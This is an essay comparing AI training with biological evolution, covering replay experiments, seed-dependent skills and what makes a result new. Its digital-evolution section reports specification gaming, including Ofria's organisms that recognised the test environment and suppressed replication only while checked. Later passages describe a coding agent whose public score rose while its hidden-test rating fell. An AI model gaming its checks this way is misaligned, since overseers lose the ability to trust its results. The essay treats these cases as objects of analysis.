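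In pretraining, the loss for a given prediction doesn't depend on how good other models are. People choose the text and the scoring rule, and both can stay fixed while the model improves. Less stays fixed in reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts become its training examples. The closest parallel to animals fighting each other is a program that learns a game by playing against copies of itself, since every improvement also makes its opponents stronger. Even then, people choose the game and decide what counts as winning, whereas nobody chose the conditions under which human ancestors bred.

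Another large difference is the training text, which already contains the results of human thought. Human ancestors had to find food, raise children, and compete and cooperate in groups, while language models learn to predict what people wrote. A model can therefore pick up a joke or a method of long division without going through anything like the history that produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that you don't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. When a model resembles a person, the likeness may come from the text rather than from any similarity between gradient descent and selection.

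### Whether training corresponds to evolution or to a lifetime

So far the comparison has matched training with evolution, but people also learn during their lives. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman defends that match and pairs human learning with in-context learning. A language model learns in context when it picks up a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters.

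Buckman argues that comparing training to evolution, and in-context learning to human learning, removes several puzzles. Pretraining uses far more text than any person could read, while people can learn a skill from a handful of examples. Teaching a network one skill can also ruin its performance on another, whereas people's skills usually fade slowly. These differences are less strange if training is compared to evolution, which took billions of years and can also lose old abilities, than if it is compared to a person's education. In-context learning, like human learning, can need only a few examples.

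The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes reject this pairing. They hold that evolution mostly shaped a learning system, including the brain's layout, its ways of learning and its innate rewards, and that learning within a lifetime then produced most of what is in an adult's mind. For example, genes provide the taste receptors, but a child comes to like ice cream by eating some and finding it sweet. On this view, evolution corresponds to developers choosing an architecture, a training method and a loss, and gradient descent corresponds to the child's learning. Turing similarly compared evolution to redesigning the child machine.

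How well their pairing fits depends partly on how much of the mind is innate, which psychologists still dispute. Buckman acknowledges one of the difficulties with his own pairing, which is that a large language model has more parameters than human DNA has letters and can already do far more at the start of a conversation than a newborn baby can.

Pretraining seems to do two jobs that evolution and lifetime learning do separately in humans. A network with random parameters can't learn anything from a prompt, so pretraining gives it an ability to learn, as evolution did for babies. Pretraining also gives the network facts about history and the rules of chess, which people have to learn during their lives. Neither evolution nor lifetime learning matches all of pretraining, so which comparison fits depends on the feature under discussion.

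The argument about the genome depends heavily on whether evolution is compared to training or to the developers' design work. If evolution corresponds to training, the genome corresponds to the model's parameters, which can hold far more information. If evolution corresponds to design work, the genome corresponds to the code that sets up and trains the network. That code is much smaller than the genome's 750 megabytes, so the AI system has the narrower bottleneck. The parameters then correspond to the connections in a brain, which a person's experience changes directly, as training changes parameters.

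How efficient training looks also depends on whether it is compared with evolution or with lifetime learning. Pretraining is extremely fast compared with the evolution of the brain, but wasteful compared with a child learning to talk. The role of the loss changes too. If training corresponds to evolution, the loss corresponds to fitness, but if training corresponds to lifetime learning, the loss is more like the brain's rewards, such as the pleasure of eating something sweet. Anyone who infers AI aims from human aims has to specify which comparison they are using.

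Other conclusions hold on either pairing. Gradient descent is still a local search, and the developers still didn't write the mechanisms it produces.

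## What happens when evolution or training is run again

We can test how predictable a search is, without understanding every step, by running it again from the same starting point. AI developers can repeat a training run with a different random seed, and biologists can let identical populations of bacteria evolve side by side. If the same abilities appear every time, someone who has watched a few runs can predict the next one. Otherwise, knowing the starting point and the conditions isn't enough to predict which abilities will appear.

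### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the seas of about 500 million years ago and letting it run again, like a tape. He thought the result would be utterly unlike life today. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) quotes his doubt that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". Fossils from that time show a wide variety of body plans, only a few of which lasted. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) explains that Gould compared mass extinctions to lotteries because he saw no obvious superiority in the survivors. If a small swimming animal called *Pikaia* had died out then, there might have been no vertebrates.

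The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. According to Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes*, he compared evolution to a drop of water that runs downhill by a predictable path and always ends up in the ocean. He argued that life on Earth offers a finite number of niches, each posing problems with a finite number of engineering solutions.

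His main evidence is convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve similar traits. Organs that detect light have evolved in at least 49 lineages of animals. Australia's marsupials evolved separately from the placental mammals of other continents, yet they include counterparts of the wolf, the anteater and the flying squirrel. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) reports that C4, a complex form of photosynthesis, has evolved at least 61 times. Conway Morris's *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* adds that the rotary motor driving a microbe's tail evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms.

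A list of convergences leaves out the cases where evolution didn't repeat itself. White animals have evolved many times in snowy places, but the snow flea, which lives on the surface of snow, is black. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its fingers. We also can't use the list to estimate how likely an event was if it happened only once. Human-level language and technology have evolved in one lineage on one planet, and we would see about the same thing whether that outcome was likely or very unlikely.

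Gould and Conway Morris were also predicting different things. Orgogozo cites a forecast that any large, fast swimmer in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa will have a streamlined body, like a shark or a porpoise. Gould could accept that forecast and still deny that rerunning evolution would produce porpoises.

### Chance, history and ignorance

Gould called evolution "contingent" but never defined the word, and Blount and colleagues find two meanings in his writing. One is chance, which can make two populations diverge even if they start out identical and live in identical conditions, because different mutations arise in them or because a useful one dies out by bad luck. The other is dependence on history, when an outcome requires an earlier event that might not have happened.

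History matters when mutations affect one another. As *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains, if every mutation had the same effect on fitness regardless of which others were present, later changes wouldn't depend on earlier ones. But if mutation B helps only organisms that already carry mutation A, selection won't favor B in a population without A.

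Evolution's dependence on history produces surprises only when that history could easily have gone differently. If mutation A arises and spreads in nearly every population, mutation B will usually follow, and the outcome will be repeatable even though it depends on history. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports this combination in bacteria short of food.

A difference between two lineages may also have an ordinary cause that nobody has measured. Tobler and colleagues studied ten lineages of fish that had independently colonised springs full of hydrogen sulfide, which is poisonous to most animals. They measured the activity of 11,390 genes in the gills, and for each of the 45 pairs of lineages they counted the genes whose activity had shifted in both, relative to fish from ordinary water. Closely related pairs did not detectably share more of these shifts,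 although the researchers had expected them to because relatives share much of their genetic make-up. Pairs from springs with similar water and climate shared more of them.

The result supports Tobler and colleagues' warning that a failure to converge isn't by itself evidence of chance, although ten lineages are too few to show which features of the springs mattered. A biologist who knew only that all the springs were toxic might have attributed the differences between the fish to chance. To separate chance from unmeasured causes, researchers need to control the conditions, which is much easier in a laboratory.

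### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, his laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply until the next transfer. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample that they can later revive. Because the populations began with the same genes and live in the same conditions, lasting differences between them must come from which mutations occurred and which survived.

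The twelve populations have evolved alike in most respects. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population's fitness rose by about 70 per cent over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differed by only a few per cent. All twelve evolved larger cells and faster growth. Helpful mutations occurred in many of the same genes, but rarely at the same DNA letter. A biologist who had seen six of the populations could have predicted the fitness of the other six quite well and identified some of the genes involved, but hardly any of the exact mutations.

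The liquid contains about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria that could do so appeared in one flask but none of the others, and their descendants multiplied to several times the population's previous size.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, used the frozen samples to test two explanations for citrate use. It might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations might have prepared this population for it. If the first explanation is right, bacteria revived from early samples should evolve the trait again as often as bacteria from late ones. The team restarted the population with clones from 16 points in its history and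 replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use rarely reappeared, and only in populations founded by clones from generation 20,000 or later. This is good evidence that something in the population had changed by then.

In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) took bacteria from different periods in the population's history and gave them an engineered version of the mutation that first allowed weak citrate use. The mutation raised fitness by about 2 per cent in the strain where it had arisen. It was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20 per cent. But in the original ancestor it seemed to give a benefit of about 1 per cent, close to the smallest difference the team could measure.

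The ancestor's genes probably didn't rule out citrate use, and Leon and colleagues think competition prevented it at first. Early in the experiment, many mutations greatly improved growth on glucose, so bacteria with a 1 per cent advantage from citrate would have died out before they could improve on it. Some of the successful glucose mutations then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it beneficial again, and by then adaptation to glucose had slowed enough for weak citrate users to survive until further mutations made citrate a rich source of food.

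Other microbiologists doubted that history explained much of the 15-year delay. In *Rapid evolution of citrate utilization by Escherichia coli by direct selection requires citT and dctA*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) selected bacteria directly for citrate use, and the trait evolved quickly when the bacteria had long periods to benefit from it. In *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016) therefore asked whether intermittent selection had caused the delay. Bacteria in Lenski's laboratory get fresh glucose every day, so a weak citrate user benefits from its ability only for short periods.

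Blount and colleagues replied in 2018 that isolating the new mutants had required "prolonged, intense, and focused selection". The replays give them a stronger answer. Early and late clones faced the same conditions, so the conditions can't explain why only the late ones evolved the trait. Still, the critics showed that *E. coli* can readily evolve the trait and that a different routine would have produced it much sooner. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, a report in *The Scientist*, Taylor judged the dispute to be more about semantics than science. That seems roughly fair, because the environment can affect how much an outcome depends on history. Strong selection for citrate use makes the earlier mutations matter less.

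In the two decades since one population in Lenski's experiment evolved the Cit+ trait, no other has done so. Minnich and Hovde (2025) acknowledge this in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, while restating their side of the argument.

Evolution can also erase the effects of history. After 2,000 generations, researchers took a clone from each of Lenski's populations and let its descendants evolve on a different sugar, maltose. The clones differed widely in fitness on maltose at first, but after 1,000 generations their descendants were nearly equal. Batarseh, Batarseh and colleagues (2023), in *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress is Contingent on Genetic Background*, found that history had a more lasting effect. They took bacteria that had adapted to 42.2°C through mutations in either the *rho* or *rpoB* gene and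 kept them at 19°C for 1,000 generations. By the end, the *rho* group was 6.4 per cent fitter in the cold than the original ancestor, and the *rpoB* group only 1 per cent fitter. The groups also adapted through mutations in different sets of genes. Still, the difference between *rho* and *rpoB* accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in fitness, so knowing which gene had mutated would have improved a forecast only a little.

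### Evolution through the same genes

Outside the laboratory, similar traits often evolve through changes in the same genes. Orgogozo describes a catalogue of 1,008 cases in which researchers traced a difference between animals, plants or yeasts to a particular gene. In 611 of those cases, the gene was one of the same 111. One of them, *oca2*, is involved in the loss of body pigment in both cave fish and humans.

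These numbers probably exaggerate how repeatable evolution is. Researchers tend to check the genes that earlier studies have already implicated, and the catalogue leaves out cases where such a gene was not responsible. A survey of sticklebacks, small fish that have repeatedly lost most of their pelvis, avoids part of this problem because it also counted the exceptions. In nine of 13 populations with a reduced pelvis, a stretch of DNA that controls the gene *Pitx1* was missing. The deletions began and ended in different places, so they happened independently. Someone who predicted a change affecting *Pitx1* would have been right about two times in three, but would have had little chance of predicting the exact mutation.

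Repetition does not always show that selection has found the best solution. Scossa and colleagues note that lineages can also converge because few changes are open to them, or by genetic drift. For example, scattered groups of plants make caffeine, and the enzyme each plant uses depends largely on which members of one gene family its ancestors happened to keep.

### Training the same model again

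AI researchers usually train only one model of each size, because training is expensive. When they compare sizes, some skills seem to appear suddenly. One explanation is that a model needs a certain size to learn the skill. Another is that the scoring makes a modest improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model has to get all 40 digits of a sum right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 90 to 99 per cent and errors are independent, its chance of a perfect answer rises from about 1.5 to 67 per cent.

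In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose a third explanation based on repeated training runs. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used hundreds of random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that hadn't, with few in between.

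Suppose every training run scores either 10 or 90 per cent on a test of some skill, and larger models are more likely to score 90. If that chance rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in equal steps across six model sizes, the average score climbs smoothly from 18 per cent (0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10) through 26, 34, 42 and 50 to 58 per cent, although no single run scores anything between 10 and 90. A developer who trains one model of each size might see scores of 10, 10, 10, 90, 90 and 90, and conclude that the skill appears at the fourth size. Another developer, using different random seeds, might see the jump at the second size, or see the score jump to 90 and then fall back to 10.

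The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure, the model's worst loss on any single digit, so the mirage explanation can't account for everything. The idea that a model must reach a certain size is partly right, since no model with fewer than three layers learned the skill with any seed. But three-layer models sometimes succeeded, and success became the most common result only in larger models. A developer who trains only one model of each size could easily overestimate how large a model has to be.

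Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. Training many such models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the final parts of a finished model to random values, using 80 different seeds, and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Most runs of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to zero when questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture. At 10 per cent, some runs still scored near zero while others scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, every run did at least about as well as guessing. A model three times as large reached that level with every seed at only 10 per cent.

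This experiment is weaker evidence about difficult skills. Random guessing among four options scores 25 per cent, so the runs differed mostly in whether the model had learned to give an answer in the required form. The runs also shared most of their starting parameters, so they weren't fully independent. Still, the seeds made a large difference considering how little of the model had changed.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from scratch with ten different random seeds. Pythia's developers saved many copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. In one test, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some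 of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned at different times, though larger models learned earlier on average. When a model did learn, the probability it gave to the correct number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

The team traced this jump to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier pieces of text it draws on. Just before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Just after it, some attended to the previous item and others to the item to copy, and the model needed both kinds of head. When the researchers transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint to the earlier one, the earlier model gained most of the skill, so learning these patterns probably caused the jump.

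Ten seeds can't show that a skill is certain to appear. If the true success rate were 74 per cent, all ten runs would still succeed about one time in twenty. The largest of these models has only about a thousandth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. Since larger models learned these simple skills more reliably, a developer of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B can probably count on them. Researchers don't yet know whether skills at the limit of what today's largest models can learn also depend on the seed. Some side effects of training do vary with the seed. Emergent misalignment, for example, appeared consistently across seeds in only a few of the models that researchers have tested.

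### At which level each process is predictable

The loss is much easier to forecast than individual skills. It falls smoothly as developers increase a model's size and the computation used to train it, and formulas called scaling laws describe this decline. In the simplest ones, each doubling of size removes the same fraction of the loss that a larger model could still remove. Developers can fit such a formula to the results from small models and use it to forecast the loss of a much larger one.

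One broad measure of ability has also risen fairly steadily since 2024. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, faster than before. This is weaker evidence that training is repeatable, because the trend is based on the best models companies have produced, and companies can spend more, change their methods or discard a disappointing run. The best results could rise steadily even if runs varied a lot.

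Adding up many uncertain results can produce a predictable total. Suppose a model could learn 1,000 small skills, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of appearing. Training runs with different seeds would typically produce between about 585 and 615 of them, but nobody could predict which ones. Real skills aren't independent, since several can rely on the same attention heads, so the true variation is probably larger. Still, this is a plausible reason why the loss, which averages over every kind of text, stays smooth while individual skills appear unpredictably.

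Evolution shows a similar pattern. Fitness is more repeatable than the genes involved, and the genes are more repeatable than the exact mutations. Averaging probably explains part of this too, since the fitness of Lenski's bacteria reflects many mutations. In both processes, the most predictable quantity is also the one that selection or training acts on directly. A population that misses one useful mutation can often gain as much from another in the same gene, and a model can reach almost the same loss with or without a particular skill.

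The causes of individual results are less alike. Citrate use took so long partly because its first carriers had to compete with other bacteria. An ordinary training run has no rival lineages, although Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for room inside a small model. Size seems to make both processes more repeatable, but for different reasons. Drift is less likely to override selection in a large population, whereas a large model seems to learn the necessary attention patterns more easily.

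Evolution and training also differ in the role of chance. Nobody can record every mutation in a population and make them all happen again in the same order, but a developer who reuses the same seed, data and program should get practically the same model. What looks like chance in training is therefore mostly ignorance of which model a given seed will produce.

When runs are cheap, developers can benefit from the variation between seeds. If a skill has a 30 per cent chance of appearing in each run, five runs give an 83 per cent chance of getting it at least once. Developers could also copy Blount's experiment by restarting a model from several checkpoints with the data in a new order, to see when the skill becomes more likely to appear. But with the largest models, even a second full run may cost too much. Their developers are then more like a biologist studying the history of life, who can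 see only one run and has to guess how others would have gone.

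## Whether unpredictable results are new results

A result can be unpredictable without being new. Nobody can predict the roll of a die, but each roll gives one of six numbers we already know. So even if nobody could have predicted what a lineage or a training run would produce, that doesn't show that the product is new.

A hundred rolls of a fair die have 6¹⁰⁰ possible results, or about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷, so whatever series someone rolls is unpredictable and has almost certainly never come up before. But every such series has the same surprisal, about 258 bits, and hardly any of them differ in a way that matters to anyone. When people call something new, they usually mean that it is of a new kind or does something that earlier things didn't.

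New things can be predictable. Gustave Eiffel's engineers worked out the shape and height of his tower on paper before anyone dug the foundations, yet when it opened in 1889, it was the tallest structure people had ever built.

### New to whom

Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A child who notices that adding the odd numbers in order always gives a square (1 + 3 + 5 = 9) has had a psychologically creative idea, but Greek mathematicians knew the rule more than two thousand years ago.

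Evolution has no ideas, so the nearest equivalent of psychological creativity is newness to an observer, such as a biologist who first sees a trait. People who write about AI sometimes confuse this with newness in history. OpenAI researchers once announced that a GPT model had "found" the solution to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, the model had retrieved a solution that was already in the literature, so it was new only to people who hadn't read it.

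Whether something is new in history also depends on how we describe it. Dozens of animal lineages have independently evolved organs that detect light. The most recent of these organs may have had a new arrangement of cells, but other animals could already detect light.

A result would be new in a stronger sense if nobody could have stated it beforehand, even as one possibility among many. A series of a hundred die rolls isn't new in this sense, since a short program could in principle print every such series. Neither is Eiffel's tower, which his engineers had already drawn. Anything new in this sense is unpredictable, because nobody can predict what nobody can state. But a result can be unpredictable without being new in this sense, as the die rolls are.

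### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also sorted creativity into three kinds, based on how a new idea relates to the possibilities people already had. Currie and Turner, who argue that evolution is creative, find biological parallels for all three.

Combinational creativity joins familiar things. Bacteria can pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, so a gene that is old in one species can give another a trait it never had. An OpenAI model did something similar in May 2026 when it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The conjecture had been open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before,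 so the new part was the combination.

In exploratory creativity, someone searches a set of possibilities without changing its limits. Lenski's bacteria did the equivalent when they evolved larger cells and faster growth. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides an AI example. It examines systems in which a language model keeps rewriting programs and an automatic test selects among the versions. The most common kind of edit adjusted a numerical setting without changing the program's method.

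Transformational creativity changes what is possible. A single cell can't grow beyond a certain size, but once organisms with many cells evolved, bodies could be much larger and different cells could do different jobs. On a far smaller scale, one of the programs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded built its solution around a polygon with 14 corners, and the language model replaced this with two heptagons that shared a centre. Later edits could make one heptagon larger than the other, which no adjustment to a single regular polygon allows.

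Describing a change of polygon in the same terms as the evolution of many-celled life may seem generous. Currie and Turner acknowledge that how common transformation is depends on how strictly we define it. They count earthworms as an example, since earthworms change the soil so much that different organisms can live in it. They also doubt that humans transform their possibilities very often.

None of the three kinds requires unpredictability. For example, a breeder who crosses a horse with a donkey combines two species and knows she will get a mule.

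### Unpredictable in principle

In the 1920s, the philosophers now called the British emergentists argued that evolution had produced qualities nobody could have predicted, even in principle. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), C. D. Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who knows the laws of physics and can carry out any calculation. Broad thought the archangel could work out the structure of ammonia, and perhaps what ammonia does to the nose and the nerves, but not what it smells like. Conwy Lloyd Morgan argued in *Emergent Evolution* (1923) that even complete knowledge of the world before life or mind arose would not have been enough to predict either.

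If the emergentists were right, some results would be unpredictable because of how the world is and not because of our ignorance, and it would be reasonable to infer that those results are new. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim objected in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that nothing is unpredictable in itself. A trait of a whole is emergent relative to a theory and a list of facts about the parts if the theory can't be used to deduce the trait from those facts. A trait can therefore stop being emergent when the theory improves. Broad had used chemical compounds as examples of emergence, and within two years of his book physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain how atoms bond. A trait can also stop being emergent when facts are added to the list. If the facts about hydrogen include that it forms a transparent liquid when it combines with oxygen in a certain way, the transparency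 of water follows trivially.

Hempel and Oppenheim showed that failing to predict something today is weak evidence about the thing itself. They didn't show that a future theory will let anyone deduce the smell of ammonia, and philosophers still disagree about whether one could. The first water in the universe was new in history, whether or not an observer could have deduced that it would be transparent.

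The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a kind of emergence that depends less on what people know. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The R-pentomino, a pattern of only five live cells, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. Nobody has a formula for this number, so the way to find it is to run the game.

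Bedau's definition doesn't require anyone to be surprised, unlike the test for emergence in artificial life. A better theory of the parts wouldn't help predict the result either, because the rules of the Game of Life are already completely known. But it is usually hard to prove that no shortcut exists, and the same process can have a shortcut for one quantity but not another. For example, developers can forecast a large model's loss from smaller models, but they have no comparable way to work out its parameters.

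Weak emergence doesn't imply newness either. The R-pentomino settles down after 1,103 steps every time it runs. The thousandth run is as hard to shorten as the first, but it produces nothing new.

### Surprises in digital evolution

Researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures know every rule of the process and still fail to predict its results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of this. In many of them, the researchers had chosen a score that didn't measure what they wanted.

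Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that could jump. He first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower evolved that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest. Some creatures now did nearly ten times as well. They had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

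Under the second score, a creature that turned upside down gained roughly its own height without jumping. This result was new to Krcah, although falling over is not new in history. It was also predictable in principle, because anyone who had thought of it could have deduced it from the scoring rule.

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms that copy themselves, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They passed the test and then replicated faster outside it. The strategy surprised Ofria,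 but it wasn't new, since animals were playing dead long before there were computers.

Another contributor, Antoine Cully, was working with colleagues on how a six-legged robot could walk. They wanted a gait for every pattern of foot use, including one in which no foot touched the ground, which they assumed was impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait has a better claim to be new in history, at least among robots, but it still came from a set of possible leg movements that the team had fixed before the search began.

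We can't use these stories to estimate how often digital evolution surprises people. Lehman and colleagues advertised for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers whose results matched their expectations had nothing to submit. The stories do show that surprises have occurred in many laboratories. Most of the people who were surprised are co-authors, so the accounts of what they expected are mostly first-hand.

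### Uses that nobody can list

Cully's elbow-walking robot might suggest that algorithms can find only what their programmers unknowingly built into them. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue for something like this in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), but think living things are different.

Their argument starts with the uses of things. In an example Kauffman has often used, a screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, prop a door open or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody can list all its uses, because they depend on what else is around, and no rule generates the next use from the earlier ones. The same is true of organisms' parts. Kauffman's favourite case is the swim bladder, an air-filled sac that helps many fish control their depth, which he says evolved from the lungs of early fish. Once there were swim bladders, a worm could evolve to live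 only inside them. Someone who knew all about the first lungs could not have listed that worm as a possibility.

An algorithm, by contrast, starts with definitions someone has given it. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block to use. If its program doesn't include the fact that the block is heavy and hard, the robot can't deduce that the block will crack a coconut. They conclude that an algorithm can only search a space of possibilities fixed beforehand, whereas life keeps adding new possibilities to its space.

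Fixing the set of possible results in advance is less restrictive than it sounds. If each character on a page is one of 26 letters or a blank, a page of 1,000 characters has about 10¹⁴³¹ possible versions, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The set already includes every such page that anyone will ever write, but we would still call some of them new. Writers have to find the pages worth reading, and no one can survey the whole set to do it.

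DNA sequences form a space of this kind too. A program could in principle print every sequence up to a given length, and the genomes of fish with swim bladders would be among them. The printout wouldn't show what each sequence does in a particular animal and place, which Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman say nobody can list. But a list of computer programs wouldn't show what each program does in a particular setting either.

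Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition that shows how code can acquire a use that nobody listed. The entries were programs that played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One was an evolved neural network that could request squares extremely far away, and it won many games by doing so immediately. Its opponents tried to extend their record of the board as far as the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. A move, which under the rules only claims a square, had also become a way to disable the opponent.

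A programmer fixes even less of the search space when the search uses physical equipment. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported trying to evolve an electronic circuit that would oscillate regularly. One circuit instead worked as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers. The researchers had fixed which components the search could connect, but not everything those components could do together in that room.

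The coconut argument is therefore convincing only if the robot has to deduce everything before it acts. A robot that drops things on coconuts and records what happens doesn't need a list of uses, just as natural selection didn't need one to turn a lung into a swim bladder.

The argument is stronger against algorithms whose measure of success never changes. A worm that lives in swim bladders succeeds in a way that was impossible before fish had them, whereas Krcah's creatures always had to maximise the score he had set. Some digital evolution has no such score. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, from around 1990, programs competed for memory and processing time. Some short programs evolved that couldn't copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying instructions instead, much as a parasite uses its host. But digital worlds like Tierra have tended to stop producing new kinds of organism, while life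 has kept producing them for more than three billion years. Nobody has shown that this difference between life and the systems people have built holds for every possible algorithm.

### Programs that a language model rewrites

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and passes some of the better ones to a language model, which writes altered versions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each version, and the high scorers become the basis for the next round.

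Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but no loops of three or four links. An ordinary search would add and remove links one at a time. AlphaEvolve can instead alter a program that generates the network, which helps because the best networks often have short descriptions in code. It can also evolve programs that search for networks. Each search program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored by the best network it finds.

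Selection here resembles natural selection, but the variation is not blind in the same way. The language model has learned from human code and mathematics, and it proposes changes that fit the program in front of it. Still, Georgiev and colleagues found that a search using only the most capable models sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used cheaper models too. They suggest that the cheaper models help because their ideas, though generally worse, are more varied.

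One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 grid can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of smaller 2 × 2 grids, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7, or 49. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* presents a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The saving grows when a program applies the method repeatedly. For two 64 × 64 grids, it needs 48³ = 110,592 multiplications instead of 49³ = 117,649, about 6 per cent fewer.

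AlphaEvolve's method is new in history only if it is described carefully. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, according to a footnote quoted in the forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found*. Those methods can't be used repeatedly on larger grids, and AlphaEvolve's was the first with 48 multiplications that could be. A mathematician in 1969 could already have described exactly what such a method would have to do and asked whether one existed.

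Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several. A rediscovered solution is not historically new, and it may not have been new even to the system if it was in the language model's training text.

A better score doesn't show that a program contains a new idea. In 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the lines of code added during a search were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same run. Changes to a program's structure were among the edits most likely to raise the score, but the systems spent more of their effort adjusting numbers. Some gains also didn't carry over to new tests. On one programming problem, a system's public score improved while its rating on hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

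### Erdős's open problems

An AI system can't copy the answer to an open problem, so a correct solution is good evidence that the result is historically new. But companies that announce solutions seldom say how many problems their systems failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoided this omission by choosing the problems first. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he thought especially difficult and interesting. Five AI models got one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

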